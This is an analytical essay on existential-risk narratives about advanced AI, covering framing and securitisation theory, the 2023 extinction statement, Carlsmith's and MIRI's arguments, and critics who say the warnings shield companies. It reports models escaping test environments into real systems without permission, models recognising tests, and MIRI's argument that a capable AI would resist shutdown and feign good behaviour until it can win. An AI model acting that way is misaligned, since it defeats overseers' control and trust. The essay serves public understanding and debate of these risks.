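# Existential-risk narratives about advanced AI: how they are framed and what political work they do

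## What existential-risk narratives are and how they reached politics

Existential-risk narratives about advanced AI are accounts of how AI could kill all humans or permanently take control of the future from them, and of what people should do to prevent this. They began among a few mathematicians and philosophers. Since 2023, the heads of AI companies, prize-winning computer scientists and senior politicians have repeated them, while critics have disputed both whether the danger is real and how talk of it affects politics. These disputes are separate, because whether a warning is true doesn't determine whether its political effects are good.

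The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in 2002. His 2013 definition, which Hobson and Corry (2023) quote in *Existential security*, covers both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for instance if people lived on under machines they could never again overrule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly treats literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. Bostrom's definition is also partly moral, because someone has to decide which futures are "desirable".

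*Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It doesn't require malice. For example, a chatbot trained on customers' approval may learn to flatter customers instead of informing them. In a weak system, misalignment is a nuisance that engineers can fix, but according to existential-risk narratives, nobody would be able to fix it in a superintelligence.

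Critics of these narratives emphasize the *present harms* of AI, meaning damage from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, worsened working conditions and deepfakes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) add society's dependence on privately held infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Present and future harms are harder to separate than either side tends to suggest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. These were present events and also small instances of the loss of control described in existential-risk warnings.

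### From prediction to narrative

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). On its own, this is a prediction, with an outcome, a probability and a time frame.

A narrative has actors, a cause, a turning point and a remedy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) identifies all four in *The Problem*, a 2025 text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. In this reading, the actors include laboratories that do not take the danger seriously and a public that stands to lose everything. The cause is misalignment, and the turning point comes when AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to pursue its own ends. The remedy is an international effort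 to halt or strictly regulate development before then, with an "off switch" in place.

Opponents of the warning tell stories with the same parts. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare MIRI's text with a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a leading advocate of *accelerationism*, the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. In his story, the heroes are builders, the danger is stagnation, and the remedy is more technology. The third text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers focus on marginalised communities and defend the right to refuse harmful systems outright. One text per camp is a small sample. MIRI's writers are among the most certain that superintelligence would be fatal, and many people who share their worry are far less certain.

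A narrative can be true. A doctor's account of an epidemic has patients, a pathogen, a peak and a vaccine, and it may be right in every detail. The form is worth studying because people act on such accounts before anyone can check the ending. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that narratives about AI affect its design, use and regulation. That is plausible in general, but each supposed case of influence needs its own evidence.

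### Frames, imaginaries and securitisation

Scholars have three main tools for this kind of analysis, each working at a different scale. The first is used to study a text, the second a society's picture of its future, and the third a bid for emergency powers.

The smallest is the *frame*. The political scientist Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable and memorable. He says a frame can define a problem, diagnose a cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. For example, someone who calls a chatbot's invented legal citation a "defective product" has chosen a problem (a faulty good), a cause (the manufacturer), a judgement (negligence) and a remedy (liability law).

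Entman's best evidence that wording matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told subjects that a disease would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of subjects, but that share fell to 22% when the experimenters described the same option as one in which 400 people would die. Much writing on AI ignores Entman's caution that salience depends on the audience as well as the text, so finding a frame in a document does not show that readers adopted it.

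Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, defines *sociotechnical imaginaries* as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that advances in science and technology are supposed to bring about. A government acts on one when it spends heavily on data centres because its ministers believe an AI-driven economy is the nation's destiny. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit than frames, less tied to a single issue and closer to the exercise of state power. The program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* adds that an individual's vision, however persuasive, becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real.

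By that test, a manifesto is at most a candidate for an imaginary. Oldenburg and Papyshev call imaginaries "rhetorical frames", which blurs the distinction between imaginaries and frames. Their close reading of three texts can show what the writers envisage, but not how many institutions have adopted that vision. The concept is also about *desirable* futures, which makes it harder to apply to human extinction, although warnings of extinction usually include a good future too, in which people solve alignment first.

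The third tool is *securitisation*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the old link between security and survival but asked how speakers turn an issue into a matter of life and death, rather than which dangers exist. Their theory does not address whether a threat is real. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe how an actor presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object" (whatever needs protecting, traditionally the state) and asks an audience to accept measures outside ordinary politics. If the audience refuses, the actor has only attempted securitisation.

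In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States launch a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence. MIRI wants the opposite. Appeals to survival can justify a race as easily as a halt, and which one they support depends largely on whether they aim to protect a nation or humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the appeal on humanity's behalf *macrosecuritisation*.

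### The sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the most famous version of the warning, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

The statement performs Entman's four functions unevenly. It defines the problem as "extinction", which leaves out the wider half of Bostrom's definition and every present harm. The only cause it gives is "from AI". Governments order nuclear wars, but the statement lists AI as if no one were making it, although several of the people building it signed. It also doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so it is compatible with misalignment, a terrorist using a capable model, and a military race between states, which would call for quite different policies.

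The moral judgement is in the phrase "should be a global priority", which ranks the problem without blaming anyone. The word "global" spreads the duty over everyone. The remedy, "mitigating", is more an aim than a measure, so a campaigner for a worldwide ban and a chief executive who wants to hire more safety researchers could both sign without giving anything up.

These gaps were at least partly deliberate. The AI researcher David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed one sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. According to the Center's introduction, the statement was meant to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Including either a mechanism or a policy would have worked against that purpose because fewer experts would have signed.

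The statement drew a broad range of signatories, more than 300 on the day of release according to Fortune (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of the three leading laboratories of the time, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Bill Gates also signed, as did the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that the leaders of Meta did not sign.

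The same release calls it crucial to address the negative effects of AI that people already feel. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, asks for guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war. The organisers therefore acknowledged present harms and had remedies in mind, but the sentence spread without these points, which were in the press release.

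Whether the sentence is an act of securitisation is less clear than Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest. In coding 25 American texts, they distinguish a grammar of *threat*, with a clear antagonist, urgency and exceptional measures, from a grammar of *risk*, in which officials manage diffuse dangers through ordinary regulation. They class the statement as threat-based macrosecuritisation. Humanity is clearly the referent object, and the statement compares AI to nuclear war, which has a long history of emergency politics. But the signatories name no antagonist, ask for no exceptional measure, and use the words "risk" and "mitigating". The classification rests almost entirely on AI being listed alongside dangers such as nuclear war. It would be fairer to say that the statement makes emergency measures easier to justify without requesting any.

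### From Good to Coxon

The idea took almost sixty years to get from a technical essay to that list of names. The main steps are these:

- **1965:** The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind (some reference lists date the essay to 1966).
- **2014:** In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom worked this speculation up into a book-length argument that such a machine might escape human control, with fatal results.
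- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety released its sentence, which Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, echoed before the European Parliament that September.
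- **September 2025:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title is its thesis.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with the charge that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

According to Huamani, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Politicians in both American parties responded within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier warnings of the same kind since 2023, several of them from more senior people. Jan Leike's post making a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since by September 2026 a large majority of Americans already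 opposed new data centres near them. Another explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. True claims can spread this way as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the danger.

The frame had changed since 2023, when the signatories wrote "from AI". Coxon named two companies and accused them of recklessness, which identified a culprit and sharpened the moral judgement. The frame was still weak on remedies. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never said what anyone was supposed to do. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* had similarly objected that the questions in the pause letter left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and no specific pathway to extinction. That was a little unfair to the letter, which did make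 one concrete request.

### Where the views part

People who agree on this history still disagree about what the warnings do, and their disagreement involves five questions. The first is whether the warnings rest on a sound account of what a very capable machine would be, with its own goals and a drive for power, or project human traits onto software. The second is whether public attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, as the *distraction hypothesis* holds, or whether concern about both grows together. The third is how far legislators have turned from systems in use to systems that do not yet exist. The fourth is whose interests the warnings serve. They may have helped the companies that repeat them, the organisations that campaign on them or the governments that want more control over the technology, but they may also have seriously harmed some of these groups. The fifth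 is who must answer for the danger and who gets a say in what to do about it, which the 2023 statement left open by giving the cause as "AI".

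## The warning as its authors give it

People who believe the warning disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but most of them make the same basic argument. They argue that AI may become more capable than humans, and that nobody knows how to give it reliably good aims. A capable system with bad aims would resist correction, and humanity might not survive to try again. Carlsmith (2021) set out this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and put a probability on every step. Four years later, MIRI made the same argument in *The Problem* with much less doubt.

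### From capable machines to catastrophe

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Evolution could enlarge the human brain only as far as the birth canal allowed, while a company can often get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human games or strategy and surpassed every human player within three days. MIRI expects AI to overtake scientists and engineers in much the same way, especially once it does the research needed to improve itself.

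Carlsmith shares the general picture but is wary of a popular analogy, which holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can steer the AI they build.

MIRI is most pessimistic about steering AI systems. Engineers set up a learning procedure that adjusts a vast network of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing the AI's behaviour line by line, and they can't tell what the system's aims are by inspecting the trained network. A system may also score well for reasons that later stop holding. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured humans who left descendants. It produced humans who like sugar and fat, and those tastes were a good guide to nutrition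 until people invented junk food.

*Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a superhuman system to pursue, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. On this view, stories about genies who take wishes too literally are too optimistic, because they assume that a person can give the genie a goal, which engineers don't yet know how to do with an AI system.

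MIRI argues that a wrong aim would matter because a system able to finish long projects in the real world would need to work around obstacles, and people trying to switch it off or change its goal would be obstacles too. The chess program Stockfish has this kind of persistence without malice or emotions, working around every obstacle its opponent creates. Nor would the system need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, since it can't complete its task while off. Power and resources also help with almost any aim, a pattern known as instrumental convergence.

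Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technologies because a planning system with bad objectives would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread. He therefore focuses on power-seeking, since he thinks people would probably notice and fix AI's many other possible failures before they became existential.

The two texts differ most clearly on whether people could learn from failure. MIRI says a system capable of taking over has good reason to behave well until it can win, so people can learn little from its conduct in tests. Testing it is like judging whether a politician would abuse power by watching them play a board game. MIRI concludes that the real test happens only once. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models which recognise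 tests are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

Carlsmith expects more chances to respond. He thinks weaker systems may steal money or seize infrastructure and get caught, after which companies would recall products and governments would pass laws or agree on bans. Countries have cut back on nuclear power after accidents and largely avoided human cloning. But he says this process could fail if capabilities rose very quickly, or if cautious companies lost ground to careless ones.

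A small test of this came in the summer of 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and the warning produced a brief correction. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

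### Putting numbers on the steps

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for those plans, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or hacking | 65% | 65% |
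| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

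In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

Timing explains little of this gap. Even if it were certain that people could build such systems and would want to, Carlsmith's other estimates would multiply to only about 10%. He thinks it more likely than not that safe systems won't be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use, and that people would probably keep control even if dangerous systems did a trillion dollars of damage. MIRI rejects both judgements. The two figures are also not fully comparable, because MIRI assumes that governments fail to act, while Carlsmith allows for regulation and public backlash.

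Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A long chain of premises can also make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain and each added premise lowers the product. To reach 90% over six premises, a forecaster needs about 98% on each. Carlsmith rebuilt the argument with three premises and got 5% again, though he admits this was a weak check because he was used to his original numbers. He adds that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI.

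The 65% in the top row is probably the most outdated estimate. When Carlsmith wrote, the leading language model was GPT-3, which mainly continued the text it was given. Five years later, according to Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, models "hacked their way out" of secure test environments and into real companies.

### The machine, the misuser and the race

The argument so far centres on a rogue machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the same story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "anyone" they mean any builder. In their account, it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds superintelligence, or whether the country is a democracy. MIRI says that a developer wouldn't "have" an artificial superintelligence (ASI) because "the ASI has you". On this view, no builder is safe, so nobody should build it.

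The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this emphasis is a mistake. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies. If a small group asked an AI to help design a pathogen, the harm would come from the AI doing exactly as they wished, so better alignment with its users would make things worse.

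Nielsen worries that many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue machine implausible. He also argues that much alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In this account the villain is a human being, and the natural remedies are to restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities or not to create them.

Coxon blames competition between AI companies. Nolan reports that he criticized his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the safety work inadequate for the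 pressure it is under, not fake. Coxon also said private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what comes next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing on. His claim is more modest than the headlines suggested, and more plausible because it doesn't require anyone at either company to be wicked or stupid.

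Coxon's account depends on one of the others, because a race is only as dangerous as what it produces. People who mainly fear misuse have a reason to want the most responsible company or country to win, while people who fear a rogue machine see no benefit in coming first. Someone who hears only that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore conclude either that their own side should hurry or that everybody should stop.

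### The arithmetic of priority

Many holders argue that extinction deserves priority even if it's unlikely. The usual way to make the case is with *expected deaths*, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive today:

- A 10% chance of killing everyone gives 800 million expected deaths.
- A 1% chance gives 80 million.
- A 0.001% chance, or one in 100,000, gives 80,000.

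These numbers are a way of comparing dangers of different sizes, much as an insurer would. They are not forecasts, since in this simple case either everyone dies or nobody does.

If the risk is 10% or 1%, the argument does not depend on concern for future generations. Evan Hubinger estimates a risk of more than 10% within a decade, which amounts to at least 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die annually from all causes. A 1% risk over the same decade amounts to 8 million a year, which would still rank among the world's largest health problems. At 0.001%, the figure is 8,000 a year, far fewer than malaria kills, and someone who cared only about people alive today could reasonably give AI a low priority.

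Expected deaths measure the size of a problem, which is only part of what a government needs to know. Cutting a 1% risk by a hundredth would save 800,000 lives in expectation, while the same proportional cut to a 0.001% risk would save 800. The case for the cut is weaker if nobody knows how to make it, or if it delays life-saving medical uses of AI.

Counting future generations greatly increases the expected loss of life from extinction. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people born every century. That makes 80 trillion future people, 10,000 times the number alive now. A 0.001% risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 800 million lives, the same as a 10% risk when only people alive today are counted.

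However, these extra people would never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss comparable to death. Counting them also makes some futures without mass death look catastrophic, such as one in which humans survive but hold no power. Carlsmith notes that if existential catastrophe is defined as a drastic fall in the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could, awkwardly, count as one.

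Multiplying probability by stakes becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. Suppose a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. If the man thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives in expectation. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, and most people take it as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

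There is also no data that could distinguish a 0.001% risk from a 0.00001% risk, yet the choice between them changes the answer a hundredfold. It is not obvious whether a small effect would raise or lower the risk, either. A campaign against superintelligence might slightly lower it, or slightly raise it by convincing a government that AI is a decisive weapon. Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one.

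Most people who hold this view reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range is 1%. That answers the mugging objection, but it doesn't show how reliable the larger numbers are. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified loss of human control. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question or the mix of respondents must have affected the answers. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, at more than 50%. Such figures are good evidence that many experts are worried, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

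### Why they say it in public

People who give this warning hope, first of all, to get the risk discussed openly. MIRI says that rapid progress caught governments and voters "flat-footed", while many outsiders took talk of extinction for advertising. Coxon wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt", and he left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't show that he is right. Marks added that more senior employees are more concerned.

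Outsiders can use public admissions of this kind. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders cited them when he announced plans for a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Outsiders may also be able to use financial law. Nolan points out that OpenAI and Anthropic must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before they sell shares to the public. A company would find it awkward to omit extinction from its prospectus after its own head of alignment science had put the chance above 10%.

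People who hold this view also want governments to prepare before the danger is obvious. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI made this case in *Taking control*, written before the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Only a few companies could then build the most advanced systems, and the chips they needed were expensive and concentrated in a few places, so governments could control development unusually easily. MIRI adds that shutting AI down will become more costly as economies come to depend on it. The argument for early action is strong even if the probability of catastrophe is modest, as long as the early steps are cheap and reversible.

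People who warn of existential risk from AI disagree about how blunt to be. The organisers of the 2023 statement left out causes and policies so that more people would sign. MIRI was blunter. In *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a grant-maker recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-staffed or more prestigious groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". A warning with a 90% probability and a single remedy is easier to act on than one with a range from 1% to 40%, but it loses more credibility if events are less dramatic.

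### From testing to a halt

The mildest demand is for companies to test their own models. Under a *responsible scaling policy*, a company checks its systems for dangerous capabilities and promises safeguards to match. Miotti thought this got the burden of proof backwards. In other high-risk industries, a company must show that its plans are safe, whereas these policies let development continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous. Companies also set their own limits, and the policies made an exception for the race that Coxon later described by letting a company abandon its limits if it judged a competitor to be more reckless.

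Miotti proposed three measures instead:

- **Proof of safety:** Companies would have to present evidence that a powerful system was safe before they developed it.
- **A cap on computing power:** Governments would forbid anyone to train a system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- **A single international project:** A body called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would be the only one allowed above the cap. It would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting development or withdrawing a model, and regulators would rehearse its use in drills.

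Miotti described the cap as around the size of ChatGPT. Leading models have since far exceeded it, so the same limit today would stop companies from training anything close to their current products.

By 2026 some demands for restraint came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan, which is a weaker demand than calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for all companies. Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon believed agreements between American laboratories to pace their work had become more viable. Coxon also urged researchers to call for different conditions, so the complaint that he offered no remedy was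 somewhat overstated.

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" and then use it. They would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who reject a full ban will still support building the switch, because it could also contain smaller accidents. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, has discussed chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*.

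MIRI would keep the ban at least until scientists agreed that people could build superintelligence without destroying themselves. Its own argument makes that condition very hard to meet. If the decisive test of an alignment theory can happen only once, with a machine that could take over, scientists would have to agree before anyone had run it. MIRI accepts that the work could take several generations of researchers, which makes its "halt" closer to a permanent ban for everyone now alive.

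## The view that the warning hides present harms and shields companies

A loose group of critics thinks talk of extinction helps companies get away with harm their AI systems already do. Even a permanent ban on superintelligence would leave today's systems running. In Amazon warehouses, software works out workers' routes, monitors their bathroom breaks and automatically fires people who fall behind, according to *The Politics Of Superintelligence* by James O'Sullivan, one of these critics, who lectures on digital humanities at University College Cork. The best known are Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* together; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app.

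These critics claim that the warning takes attention away from present harms, makes very powerful AI seem inevitable, casts the people building AI as humanity's guardians, and narrows the range of people who count as experts. They often treat these four claims as one, but a reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest. None of the claims depends on the warning being false, although most of these critics think it is.

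### Whose danger counts

O'Sullivan describes the hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse and sexual violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it out. The work protects users but traumatises the workers, who rarely come up in discussions of AI ethics. He thinks debates about whether AI will abolish all jobs are also harmful, because they make the misery of monitored workers look temporary.

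Critics made this complaint before the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. In early May, Fortune (2023) reported worries that hype about superhuman machines was distracting from safeguards on products already in use. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead AI ethics at Google, was upset that Geoffrey Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade there. Whittaker told Fast Company that Hinton was on an "autumn-years redemption tour".

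Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length from another interview, in which Whittaker made the complaint a moral one. She said that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, and that waiting for a danger that reaches everyone implies those threats "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

People who give the warning can answer that extinction would kill the poor too, and that counting expected deaths gives nobody extra weight for being rich. But Whittaker is objecting to a ranking that Hinton did make. Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* reproduces an exchange about a CNN interview in which he said Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Still, ranking one harm above another doesn't have to mean neglecting the second,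 just as a doctor who treats a heart attack before a broken arm usually sets the arm afterwards. The claim that the warning draws attention away from present harms needs evidence that people have stopped working on them.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that people who overstate AI's abilities encourage armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and make newcomers more likely to accept its mistakes. If that is right, exaggeration causes present harms as well as hiding them. This is plausible for advertising but less obvious for warnings, since a hospital manager who hears that AI might kill everyone could just as easily decide not to buy it.

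### Inevitable machines and reluctant guardians

Since the middle of the last century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks that timeline is convenient, because it is near enough to justify huge investments and far enough off to postpone accountability. Investors then fund what they expect, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back for fear of handicapping their own companies, so the forecast helps bring about the future it describes.

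The slipping of forecast dates is now a poor argument, because models have broken out of test environments and into real companies, which wouldn't happen if the field had stalled. The feedback loop is a better argument, since it could operate whether or not the forecasts were right.

AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, makes a more careful version of the point. It objects to treating a guess about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the range of a human mind) as a fixed fact that all other policy must fit around. Müller and Spielkamp want societies to treat AGI as something they can promote or avoid. This criticism applies more to company chiefs than to campaigners. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", while the campaigners at MIRI propose a ban, which would be pointless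 if superintelligence were inevitable.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also blames the term "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project, and she argues that it was a marketing term from the start. It now covers chess programs, protein-folding systems and software that is supposed to recognise criminals from photographs, so the success of one can make another that doesn't work look credible. This objection is somewhat weaker now that a single general-purpose model can translate, write code and hold a conversation. But it still applies to the one-sentence warning of May 2023, whose signatories didn't say which kind of AI they meant.

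If advanced AI is coming anyway, the remaining question is who should build it, and companies can put themselves forward. O'Sullivan calls them "reluctant guardians", who say that a less careful rival will build it first unless they hurry. "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness," he writes. Jacob Coxon, who believes the warning, described much the same reasoning among his colleagues at Anthropic. This is probably the best supported of the four claims, at least as an account of how some people in the industry justify their work.

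It is harder to establish whether the companies adopted this role as a strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with American cigarette executives, who met in December 1953 and decided to call for more research rather than attack the evidence against smoking. The nuclear industry also played down its catastrophes, whereas AI executives said their product might end civilisation. In 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings served the companies well then, because a gigantic future danger made those problems look small and the companies look indispensable.

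Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. The European Commission didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks in 2021. Its president repeated the extinction sentence in September 2023, and by his account she was pushing to water down much of the Act a few months later. That is suggestive, but ChatGPT also came out between the first two events and changed how people thought about AI. He also attributes the sentence to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many of its signatories had no AI company to protect.

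O'Sullivan also cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board tried to fire Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the company cared about profit and not about saving humanity. The episode does show that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity did little to constrain it once money and staff were at stake. But Microsoft's money and his employees' loyalty saved Altman, so the episode doesn't show that the warning protected the company.

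Gebru repeated the charge on 1 October 2026. Two days earlier, Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru said executives were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves and so escape liability under existing laws (Democracy Now!, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*). She called this *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain.

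She would rather the public discussed "faulty, unreliable systems". But a system can be both faulty and powerful, like the models that escaped in the summer of 2026.

### Who gets to be an expert

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* against talk of an AI doomsday. The editors argued that such talk fuels a race between countries, which brings tech companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and raises the risk of war with AI-powered weapons. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shut out other perspectives.

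Swoboda and colleagues reply that the warning doesn't have to involve an all-powerful machine that nations must build no matter what. Some researchers who study extreme risks worry about people using present-day tools to make biological weapons. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives.

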